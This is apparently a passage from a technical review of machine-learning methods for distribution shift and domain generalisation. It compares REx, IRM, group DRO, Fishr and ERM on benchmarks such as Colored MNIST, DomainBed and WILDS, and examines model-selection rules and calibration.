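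With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent P(Y|X) exactly, the distribution of inputs wouldn't matter either. But a model with limited capacity has to make errors somewhere, and ERM puts them where inputs are rare. A large network can fit every training example and still do badly on rare inputs, such as the 56 water birds on land. Both problems get worse if the rare inputs become common.

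Krueger and colleagues illustrate the capacity problem with a model that can't see its input at all. Inputs are of two types, COSTLY (a share q) and CHEAP, and the model has to name the type. It answers CHEAP with probability p. Answering COSTLY for a CHEAP input costs u, answering CHEAP for a COSTLY input costs v, and a right answer costs nothing. The risk is

R_q(p) = (1 − p)(1 − q)u + pqv.

With u = 1 and v = 4:

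| Probability of answering CHEAP | Risk at q = 0.05 | Risk at q = 0.15 | Risk at q = 0.5 | Highest risk for any q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 4 |

When p = u/(u + v) = 0.2, the risk is 0.8 for any share of COSTLY inputs. Every other p has a higher worst-case risk.

Suppose the training environments have q = 0.05 and q = 0.15. ERM and group DRO both learn to always answer CHEAP, because doing so has the lowest average risk, 0.4, and the lowest worst risk across the two environments, 0.6. The risk of always answering CHEAP rises to 2 if half the inputs become COSTLY. If q were above 0.2 in both training environments, both methods would learn to always answer COSTLY. Group DRO finds p = 0.2 only when q is below 0.2 in one training environment and above it in the other. ERM does not favor p = 0.2 even when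 the average q is exactly 0.2, because every p then has the same average risk.

Two environments with different shares of COSTLY inputs have equal risks only at p = 0.2, so REx finds this point from any such pair. In the example with shares of 0.05 and 0.15, V-REx (with the average risk) gives p = 0.2 + 4/β for β above 5, which is 0.24 at β = 100. MM-REx gives exactly 0.2 when λ_min is below −0.5, which puts the extrapolated share above 0.2.

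This protection doubles the average training risk, from 0.4 to 0.8, so it is a poor choice for someone who knows that the share will stay below 0.2. The label proportions also change in this example, because the input's type is its label.

Another example in the same paper combines covariate and concept shift. The input can be 0, 1 or 2. The label proportions at input 2 differ between two of the environments, and the relative frequency of inputs 0 and 1 differs between another two. Making the risks equal pushes the prediction at input 2 to 50%, where a change in label proportions can't affect the loss. It also makes the average loss the same at inputs 0 and 1. This helps if the model underfits one of these inputs, but not if the labels at one of them are noisier.

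### Colored MNIST with an imbalance

Krueger and colleagues tested this argument on three variants of Colored MNIST. Each keeps the changing link between colour and label and adds an imbalance of strength p between the training environments:

- **Class:** p is the share of digits from 0 to 4.
- **Digit:** p is the share of images that show a 1, 2, 6 or 7, after removing the digits 0 and 5.
- **Colour:** There are two versions of red and two of green, and p is the share of red images in the first red and of green images in the first green.

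The shift is smallest at p = 0.5, and at p = 0 the training environments' inputs don't overlap. V-REx was significantly more accurate than IRM on all three variants, over three runs each, using the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRM.

IRM's poor results could have come from bad settings, so each method was tested with 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance, counting how often it exceeded 50%. No combination got IRM above 50% when the imbalance was strong.

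| Variant | Level of imbalance | Settings where V-REx beat 50% | Settings where IRM beat 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | p = 0.1 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Digit | p = 0.1 | 23.7% | 0% |
| Colour | p = 0.2 | 2.0% | 0% |

Given the search, IRM probably didn't fail because of an unlucky choice of settings. The search is much weaker evidence that V-REx is practical. Only about 15 of the 340 settings worked for class imbalance and about 7 for colour imbalance, and the 50% threshold is low for a task where shape alone gives 75%. Finding those few settings would probably require data from the test environment. The class-imbalance variant also changes the label proportions, so it doesn't isolate covariate shift.

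### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, sort shifts differently. They consider the features that don't cause the label, such as the background of a photograph, and compare two environments with distributions p and q. **Diversity shift** comes from features that occur in only one of the environments. **Correlation shift** comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label. For features with separate values z, the definitions are

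D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over the values that occur in only one environment, and

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over the values that occur in both.

Each lies between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either environment. The definitions assume that label proportions are equal across environments, and Ye and colleagues suggest reweighting the examples when they differ.

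Nobody hands the developer a list of features, so the practical procedure has to learn them:

1. Train a network to tell which environment each example came from, given both the input and the label.
2. Take the internal features that the network uses, and estimate their density in each environment.
3. Assign a value to diversity shift if its density is close to zero in one environment, and to correlation shift otherwise.
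4. Approximate the two sums by sampling.

Ye and colleagues checked the procedure on Colored MNIST with one training environment, where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. The two lower rows show the results of applying the formula to the two-bit version of the task.

| Correlation shift, by how often colour agrees in the test environment | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
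| Measured | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Formula, colour only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Formula, colour and shape | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0 |

The measured values closely match the last row, so the network's features probably include shape, although the definition excludes it because shape causes the label. The estimates still rank the shifts correctly. Measured diversity shift was zero in all five cases, but 0.93 when the test digits were blue, a colour absent from training.

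Most existing datasets have mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 have diversity shift, while Colored MNIST and a modified CelebA have correlation shift. Ye and colleagues found no method that consistently beat ERM on both kinds. They caution that a larger shift doesn't necessarily mean a harder task.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls diversity shift a generalisation of covariate shift. It describes correlation shift as a latent shift, because a hidden variable may influence both the spurious feature and the label. But a covariate shift can occur without either diversity shift or correlation shift. Suppose the share of night photographs rises from 20% in one environment to 70% in another for every species. The distribution of inputs has changed, so this is covariate shift. But night photographs occur in both environments, and knowing that a photograph was taken at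 night doesn't help predict the species in either, so diversity shift and correlation shift are both zero. Such a change can hurt a model with limited capacity.

In other cases, a correlation shift is also a covariate shift. In the ten-class Colored MNIST, the digit completely determines the label, so P(Y|X) never changes when X is the whole image. Ahuja and colleagues therefore call it the covariate-shift version. If X is only the colour, P(Y|X) does change, which makes it a correlation shift for Ye and colleagues.

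Ye and colleagues separate features that overlap across environments from features that don't, and they count features that occur in only one environment only towards diversity shift. This separation also avoids the undefined P(Y|X) that Chen and Xia pointed out.

Zhang and colleagues attribute both older kinds of shift to changes in the joint distribution of core and non-core factors. In their model, core factors such as the animal determine the label, and non-core factors such as the background affect only the image. When the joint distribution changes between environments, P(X) and P(Y|X) can both change, even though the rules that produce images and labels stay fixed. They prove that a predictor generalises optimally if it ignores the non-core factors, it minimises the training loss, and the test environment contains no core factors that were absent from training. The result therefore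 doesn't guarantee that an invariant predictor trained only on adult camels will generalise to calves.

### Which shifts occur in practice

Benchmarks are a poor guide to how common each shift is, because people built or chose them to contain it. ImageNet-V2 is better evidence for photographs, since its makers tried to repeat ImageNet's data collection about a decade later. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which all 204 models lost more than 10% in accuracy on it. People can barely see the differences between the two datasets, but Ye and colleagues measured a noticeable correlation shift.

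There is more evidence for tabular data, where each example is a row of recorded facts. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), examined 169 pairs of environments, mostly American states, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. They divided each fall between changes in the inputs and changes in P(Y|X). The change in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the fall in 87.2% of the pairs.

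*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* presents a method that compares a model's errors on inputs that are common in both environments. If the model makes more errors on these inputs in the new environment, the relation between input and label must have changed. The method attributes the rest of the drop in performance to inputs that are rarer in one of the environments.

| Task | Change of environment | Fall in accuracy (points) | Part due to P(Y\|X) |
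|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Changed inputs were the main cause only for shifts over time. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain the rest. A census record doesn't describe the local economy, so two people with the same record can have different incomes in different states. Liu and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to change less in image data, because a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. The 87.2% applies only to shifts that caused a large fall in accuracy, so it may well overstate how common concept shift is among all shifts.

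In a larger version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, revised August 2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues cover eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and again find that changes in P(Y|X) are the most common shift.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden variables often cause several kinds of shift at once. If an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the label, a change in its distribution can change P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) together. In their example, the label rises with the input within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls. IRM, V-REx and group DRO behaved similarly.

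A made-up example shows why equal risks don't help. In environment A, X is spread around 0 and Y = X. In environment B, X is spread equally widely around 10 and Y = X − 20. The best single line slopes downward, and by symmetry its risk is the same in both environments. The V-REx penalty is therefore zero, and group DRO picks the same line as ERM. Reddy and colleagues recover the right slope by giving the model statistics of each environment, such as the average input. With that average as a second input, Y = X − 2 × average fits both environments exactly. To use this model in a new environment, someone must first collect inputs there to compute their average.

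*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) also states that mixed shifts, in which P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, are more common than not in healthcare. Revised treatment protocols, for example, change which outcomes follow from the same patient record.

Changed label proportions may be less harmful by themselves. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) varied the training data in a controlled experiment and tested on unchanged data. Changing the label proportions lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the inputs lowered it by about 2 points, and 0.15 caused severe failures. Label proportions would matter more where the classes are hard to tell apart, as in the example with humps, so these figures may not hold for other tasks.

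### Observed shifts or causal ones

Krueger and colleagues want a method to protect against whichever shifts the training environments show, including covariate shift. Invariant causal prediction instead assumes that the rule producing the label never changes and that interventions may alter the inputs by any amount.

Starting from the observed shifts requires no causal knowledge, and it lets a model use any relation that has proved stable. A doctor predicts illness from symptoms, which are effects of the illness, and would gain nothing by ignoring them if their relation to the illness is the same in every hospital. However, the model is protected only against shifts in directions in which the training environments differ. REx's mixtures of m environments span at most m − 1 such directions, however many inputs the model has. Some of those directions may be irrelevant, such as a difference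 in label noise.

The causal assumption covers unseen interventions if the inputs include all the causes of the label. Krueger and colleagues agree that a causal model is the right one for choosing interventions. For prediction, the assumption about inputs is strong, and tabular data often violate it.

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested the causal view on 16 tabular tasks, such as predicting diabetes, income or hospital deaths. They used research on each subject to sort features by whether those features probably cause the label. In every task, models that used all features were more accurate than models restricted to causal ones, both in the training environments and in new ones. Adding effects of the label to the causal features also improved accuracy in new environments. On the eight tasks with enough environments, IRM, REx, the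 AND-mask and the information bottleneck with IRM typically did no better than ordinary models restricted to causal or arguably causal features.

Part of the gap may come from discarding information. In the two intensive-care tasks, Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of 7,491 features as causal. But their broader selection of 1,445 arguably causal features also performed worse than the full set.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that Nastl and Hardt's study doesn't test the theory's assumptions. In the three datasets they examined, many features classified as causal were among those whose relation to the prediction target changed most, while many others were stable. Either features were misclassified or hidden variables interfered. Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory and cast doubt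 only on how often its assumptions hold, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

Machlanski and colleagues add a synthetic example,

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the others, and s is 1 in training. When s was still 1 at test time, the model with all features did better. When s was −1, the model with only x did. (The example is an odd one for a defence of causal prediction, because r appears in the rule that produces y. Changing s changes that rule, which the causal theory forbids.)

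The formula also gives the size of shift at which ignoring r becomes better than using it. If r is independent of x and has mean zero, using r with its training weights adds an error proportional to (1 − s)², and ignoring it adds one proportional to s². Ignoring r is therefore better only when s is below ½, meaning that its link with the label has lost more than half its strength. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in synthetic tests that causal features did better only under strong shifts.

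For tabular data, missing variables weaken both positions, because the training environments may contain little information about P(Y|X) in a new environment. Wang and colleagues found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and its settings mattered more than the set of distributions a method guards against. Liu and colleagues recommend recording the missing variables where possible, or collecting some labelled data from the new environment. They report that even a small validation set from the new environment helps considerably.

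## Head-to-head results on shared benchmarks

Most papers that propose one of these methods report a gain over ERM, but each used its own tasks, networks and settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) compared ERM with eight other methods, including group DRO and IRM, under identical conditions. None of the eight exceeded ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

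Their ERM also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four datasets where they made that comparison. They suspect this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They don't think this refutes the earlier papers, because other methods might gain as much from the same improvements. But it suggests that some of the reported progress came from comparing new methods with a weak version of ERM.

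### DomainBed

The software they built for the comparison, DomainBed, became the field's standard test. It includes seven image datasets. Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita and DomainNet have come up in earlier sections. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle in each environment, and OfficeHome shows 65 kinds of object as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. A test works like this:

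1. Hold out one environment for testing and train on the others.
2. Split the data of every environment 80/20. The larger part is for training and final scores, and the smaller part is for choosing settings.
3. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and train a network with each.
4. Pick one of the 20 networks with a model selection rule and record its accuracy in the test environment.
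5. Do this for every possible test environment, and repeat the whole procedure three times with new random choices.

The first study trained 45,900 networks in this way. They were all ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, except for small networks used on the two MNIST tasks. Much stronger image models exist now, so the scores are mainly useful as a historical comparison between methods.

DomainBed offers three rules for model selection. The first picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn, trains on the rest, and picks the settings that do best on average in the environments left out. The third uses held-out data from the test environment, but allows only one evaluation per combination of settings and no early stopping. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this rule an oracle and don't accept it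 as a valid way to benchmark, because it requires access to the test environment.

In their own study, average accuracy under the first rule was 67.0% for ERM, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. Under the second rule, the averages were 63.8%, 62.9% and 61.8%, and under the third they were 68.9%, 69.2% and 68.4%.

Ramé and colleagues later added Fishr and compared it with 17 other methods, taking most of the other scores from earlier papers. The table below lists the methods this report covers and CORAL, an older method that matches the covariance of the network's features across environments. The scores in the first three columns were obtained with settings chosen on test-environment data.

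| Accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six | Average of all seven | Average of all seven, settings chosen on training environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishr | 68.8 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 67.1 |
| CORAL | 58.6 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Fish | 61.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 67.1 |
| ERM | 57.8 | 70.5 | 68.7 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 67.0 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| Group DRO | 61.1 | 69.1 | 67.9 | 64.8 |
| AND-mask | 58.6 | 69.0 | 67.5 | 65.5 |
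| IRM | 67.7 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 65.4 |

Fishr beats ERM by an average of 2.1 points across all seven datasets, but about three quarters of that lead comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six, Fishr leads ERM by 0.6 points and CORAL, whose penalty doesn't use gradients, by only 0.1.

Most of the Colored MNIST gain comes from the test environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. ERM scored 28.7% there and Fishr 58.9%, a difference that accounts for about two thirds of Fishr's lead over ERM across the whole benchmark. In the other two test environments, where colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time, nearly every method reaches 70% to 75%. The training data then include the 10% environment, which makes colour a poor guide to the pooled labels.

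Fishr scored higher than ERM on all five datasets of real images, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Ramé and colleagues treat this consistency as their main result, but it depends on the range from which the search draws the penalty weight. When they made the range's upper limit ten times as high, Fishr's average fell only from 70.8% to 70.7%, but its accuracy on Terra Incognita fell from 53.6% to 52.2%, below ERM's 53.0%.

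Fish's lead over ERM is just as fragile, because it depends on which ERM scores are used. With settings chosen on training environments, Fish averaged 67.1%, 0.5 points above ERM in the table. Shi and colleagues compared the same result with the ERM scores from the first DomainBed study, which average 67.0%, so Fish led by only 0.1 points.

### What the selection rule changes

On Colored MNIST, V-REx scores 67.0% and ERM 57.8% with settings chosen on test-environment data. With settings chosen on training environments, the scores are 51.8% and 51.5%, close to the 52.1% and 52.0% in the original test of V-REx. With this second method of selection, every method scores about 10% in the environment with reversed colours, because networks that use colour have the best accuracy on the held-out training data. They are therefore selected over networks that use shape, which the search may well produce.

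Validating on one held-out training environment at a time doesn't help choose a penalty weight on Colored MNIST. The dataset has three environments, so with one held out for testing and another for validation, only one remains for training. A penalty on differences between environments is then always zero, so its weight has no effect. With this validation method, average accuracy was 34.2% for ERM, 36.3% for IRM and 32.2% for group DRO, all worse than guessing.

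Outside Colored MNIST, selecting models on test data rather than training data changes the comparison much less. It raises almost every method's scores, including ERM's, and Fishr leads ERM by 0.6 points on the other six datasets under either selection rule.

Ramé and colleagues defend selecting models on test data. They argue that choosing by training accuracy favours weak penalties, and that two models with equal accuracy on held-out training data can behave very differently elsewhere. They also find it unrealistic that anyone would deploy a model without labelling a few new examples to check it.

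However, someone who has labelled examples from the new environment can also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect a small labelled set of them. A fair test of a penalty tuned on such examples would compare it with ERM trained on them, but DomainBed doesn't make this comparison. Selecting on test data is still useful for finding out whether good settings exist.

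Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method include a rule for choosing its settings, since that choice also requires an assumption about how the test environment relates to the training ones. It is inconsistent to assume that the training environments are misleading and then use accuracy on them to set the penalty weight.

### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives each of its datasets a standard network, a standard split into training and test data, and its own metric. Shi and colleagues ran Fish on six of the datasets with the benchmark's settings and selection rule. They report both the published ERM scores and those from their own rerun.

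| Dataset | Environments | Measure | ERM, published | ERM, rerun | Group DRO | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 8 demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 72.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 5 hospitals | Average accuracy | 70.3 | 70.5 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| FMoW | 5 regions over 16 years | Worst-group accuracy | 32.8 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 34.6 |
| PovertyMap | 23 countries | Correlation over all test data | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
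| Amazon | 7,676 reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| iWildCam | 324 camera locations | F1 score | 31.0 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

Fish gains most on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments that mention different groups of people. CivilComments is also the only one of the six benchmarks whose test environments occur in training, so it suits group DRO too. Reweighting the groups during ordinary training is enough to raise the score from 56.0 to 66.2. Part of Fish's gain probably also comes from reweighting, because Fish draws each batch from a single environment, which gives small environments more influence than they have under ERM.

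On iWildCam, Fish scores 9.0 points below the published ERM result and 3.1 points below the rerun. On FMoW, Fish scores 1.8 or 3.7 points above ERM, depending on which ERM run is used. The two ERM runs therefore differ from each other by about as much as Fish differs from ERM.

The 4-point gain on Camelyon17 is uncertain, since ERM's scores there vary by 6 to 12 points between runs. Fish's reported spread is 0.07 on this dataset and 0.0 on four others. These figures are probably fractions printed beside percentages, in which case 0.07 would mean 7 points.

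### Results by kind of shift

Ye and colleagues, who distinguish diversity shift from correlation shift, ran 16 methods on both kinds of dataset. They gave a method +1 for each dataset where its accuracy was above ERM's margin of error and −1 where it was below. The scores on the four datasets with mainly diversity shift were:

| Accuracy (%) | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Average | Score |
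|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 70.5 | 0 |
| IGA | 80.9 | 63.6 | 41.3 | 95.1 | 70.2 | 0 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | 70.3 | −1 |
| V-REx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | 70.0 | −1 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | 68.9 | −1 |
| AND-mask | 79.5 | 62.0 | 39.8 | 95.3 | 69.2 | −2 |

No penalty in the table beats ERM on average. The scores are crude because they count a tiny difference as much as a large one. V-REx gets +1 for leading by 0.3 points on PACS, and group DRO gets −1 for trailing by 5.8 points on Terra Incognita. MMD, which matches feature distributions, ties for the top score of +2 even though its average is below ERM's.

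Ye and colleagues suggest that results on DomainBed are disappointing because no method suits both kinds of shift, so a method designed for spurious correlations helps little when the test images simply look different.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the kind of shift, because the rules for choosing settings also differ between datasets. It used test-environment data to choose settings for two of the three datasets with correlation shift, Colored MNIST and CelebA, but for none of the four with diversity shift. A penalty could therefore look better under correlation shift partly because it was easier to tune there.

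ERM scores 94.7% on Camelyon17 here but about 70% in the WILDS results. Differences in training between the two studies probably explain much of this gap, which is far larger than the effect of any penalty on either benchmark.

### Calibration across environments

Accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model treats environments alike. Yoshida and Naganuma therefore compared variants of IRM by their calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Their main measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

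ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/N) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. They reason that an invariant model should be equally over- or underconfident everywhere, so its ECE should vary little between environments.

Equal ECE across the training environments is weak evidence of invariance, because ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. On Colored MNIST, a model that uses only colour and is always 85% confident has an ECE of 5 points in both training environments. It is underconfident where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and overconfident where colour agrees 80% of the time. Where colour agrees 10% of the time, its ECE is 75 points. A model that uses only shape and is 75% confident has an ECE of zero at both 90% and 10% agreement.

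On the real Colored MNIST images, IRMv1, the information bottleneck with IRM (IB-IRM) and Pareto IRM were about equally well calibrated in training and test environments, while ERM was much more overconfident in the test environment. On three datasets with diversity shift, Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early to give the methods similar accuracy, then measured the variance of the ECE. The table includes IRM Game, which trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them.

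| Variance of the ECE across environments | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM | IRM Game | Pareto IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 11.2 |
| PACS | 19.9 | 23.6 | 22.1 | 16.7 | 6.2 |
| VLCS | 18.0 | 66.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 33.5 |
| Average | 13.4 | 31.1 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 17.0 |
| Average test accuracy (%) | 77.4 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 75.5 |

Yoshida and Naganuma name IB-IRM the most consistent method. Their results support this on Rotated MNIST and VLCS, but on PACS it was slightly less consistent than ERM, and IRM Game's calibration varied marginally less on average. The ranking is tentative because each method had only three runs and each dataset only one test environment. IRMv1 was the most clearly disappointing method, since its calibration varied more than ERM's on all three datasets.

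IB-IRM's result may have little to do with invariance. Its penalty discourages overconfidence in general, which Yoshida and Naganuma offer as one explanation. In the extreme case, a two-class model that always outputs 50% has an ECE of zero in every environment with balanced labels, even though it can't tell the classes apart.

Calibration could still help with model selection, as Ramé and colleagues propose for future benchmarks. In the example above, a rule based on training accuracy selects the colour model, which is more accurate than the shape model on the training data. A rule based on the ECE in each training environment would select the shape model, whose ECE is zero, compared with 5 points for the colour model. The ECE has to be computed separately for each environment, because on pooled data the colour model is right exactly 85% of the time and so looks perfectly calibrated. The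 rule also has to include accuracy, to exclude the model that always outputs 50%.

### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

Two recent reruns tested penalties covered in this report, and neither found a large gain on real images. In the *Moment Alignment* runs described in the section on Fishr, Fishr led ERM by 2.0 points with Colored MNIST included and by 0.7 without it, almost exactly as in the original Fishr results.

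*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM and IB-ERM, the information bottleneck without IRM, on two datasets with a ResNet-50. On OfficeHome, IB-ERM was worse, with 65.6% against 67.1%. On Terra Incognita it was slightly better:

| Accuracy by test location (%) | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, rerun | 52.4 | 47.4 | 55.4 | 40.8 | 49.0 |
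| IB-ERM, rerun | 56.5 | 47.7 | 58.5 | 38.4 | 50.3 |

IB-ERM originally scored 56.4% on these photographs, against 49.8% for ERM, with a single location held out. That ERM score matches DomainBed's result for location L100. The new paper lists the 56.4% as an average over all four locations, which seems to be a mistake. In the rerun, IB-ERM's score at L100 is almost exactly the same as before, but ERM does better, so the gain shrinks from 6.6 points to 4.1. Over all four locations, the gain is 1.3 points, not much more than the uncertainty of either average.

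Some newer training techniques may shrink the remaining gains or add to them. Weight averaging, for example, combines the weights of a network from several points in training, or of several networks. Ramé and colleagues left it out of their comparison, partly because it uses a different hyperparameter search, and they regard its benefits as complementary to those of a penalty. Their results therefore don't show whether Fishr would still add 0.6 points when combined with weight averaging.

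Researchers are still testing IRM on new kinds of data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), for example, examines how it handles different shortcuts in text classification.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) studies an easier problem, in which a few unlabelled examples from the test environment are available. Most existing methods still did poorly on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, and some did worse than ERM. The older methods it discusses match feature distributions, so these results are not direct evidence about penalties on risks or gradients. The paper's own method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Colored MNIST. Large gains are therefore possible on datasets with strong spurious correlations, at least with some information about the test environment.

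### Why the gains are small

Poor model selection explains the results on Colored MNIST, where V-REx looks excellent or useless depending on the selection rule. It explains little of the results on real images, because Fishr leads by the same margin and V-REx trails ERM with either kind of validation data.

A search of 20 settings may also be too small to find a good one. On the version of Colored MNIST with strongly imbalanced classes, only 4.4% of random settings got V-REx above 50%, so a search of 20 would have about a 59% chance of including one. If good settings are as rare on real images, DomainBed's results understate what the penalties can do, but most developers' own searches would understate it too.

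Having too few environments is another plausible cause. DomainBed's datasets have between three and six, including the test environment, and theorems about invariance often require more environments than spurious features. But the penalties don't do better on the datasets with hundreds or thousands of environments. In Amazon's training data, each environment is one person with about 200 reviews, so the estimates for each environment are noisy.

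How the environments differ may matter more than how many there are. In one of the mechanics problems of Yuan and colleagues, the digits are up to 100 and 90 times as stiff as the background in the two training environments, and up to 75 and 50 times as stiff in the test environments. The test environments continue the trend in the training data, as REx assumes, whereas photographs, paintings and cartoons don't form a trend that extends to sketches. The methods that use environments beat ERM in most of the paper's experiments.

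Optimisation difficulties clearly lowered some methods' accuracy. When Ramé and colleagues ran DomainBed's version of IGA on OfficeHome, it scored 56.9%, compared with 66.4% for ERM. When they applied the same penalty only to the last layer, it scored 67.2%. They think the early layers need to be able to adapt to each style of image.

Most of the gap between ERM and both V-REx and IRM comes from DomainNet, where V-REx scores 30.1% and IRM 28.0%, against 41.3% for ERM. Their standard errors there are 3.7 and 5.1 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM, so some of their runs probably collapsed. Without DomainNet and Colored MNIST, V-REx averages 76.1% and ERM 76.3%. Fixing the optimisation would probably bring V-REx level with ERM on these datasets, but there is no sign that it would put V-REx ahead.

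The view that the benchmarks don't suit the methods has better support. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the right label for a given image. If so, a penalty meant to handle relations between inputs and labels that vary across environments has little to correct. They also ask why a network should be expected to recognise cartoons after seeing only photographs, and whether ERM is already close to the best possible score. Nobody knows the upper limit on these datasets, whereas on Colored MNIST it is 75% for a model that uses only shape.

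But the benchmarks can't fully explain these results. In the tabular studies from the previous section, the relation between inputs and labels did change between environments, and the methods that use environments still did no better than ordinary training. The data lacked important variables, so an accurate invariant predictor may not have existed.

The penalties may also be failing to find an invariant predictor that does exist. The two-bit examples prove that IRMv1 can fail this way even with unlimited data, and its uneven calibration on PACS and VLCS is consistent with the same failure on real images. The evidence from Colored MNIST is more favourable for V-REx and Fishr, which both come close to the accuracy of a network trained without colour when batches are large and settings are well chosen. Nobody has labelled which features are invariant in real photographs, so accuracy alone can't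 show whether a penalty failed to find them or found them without improving accuracy.
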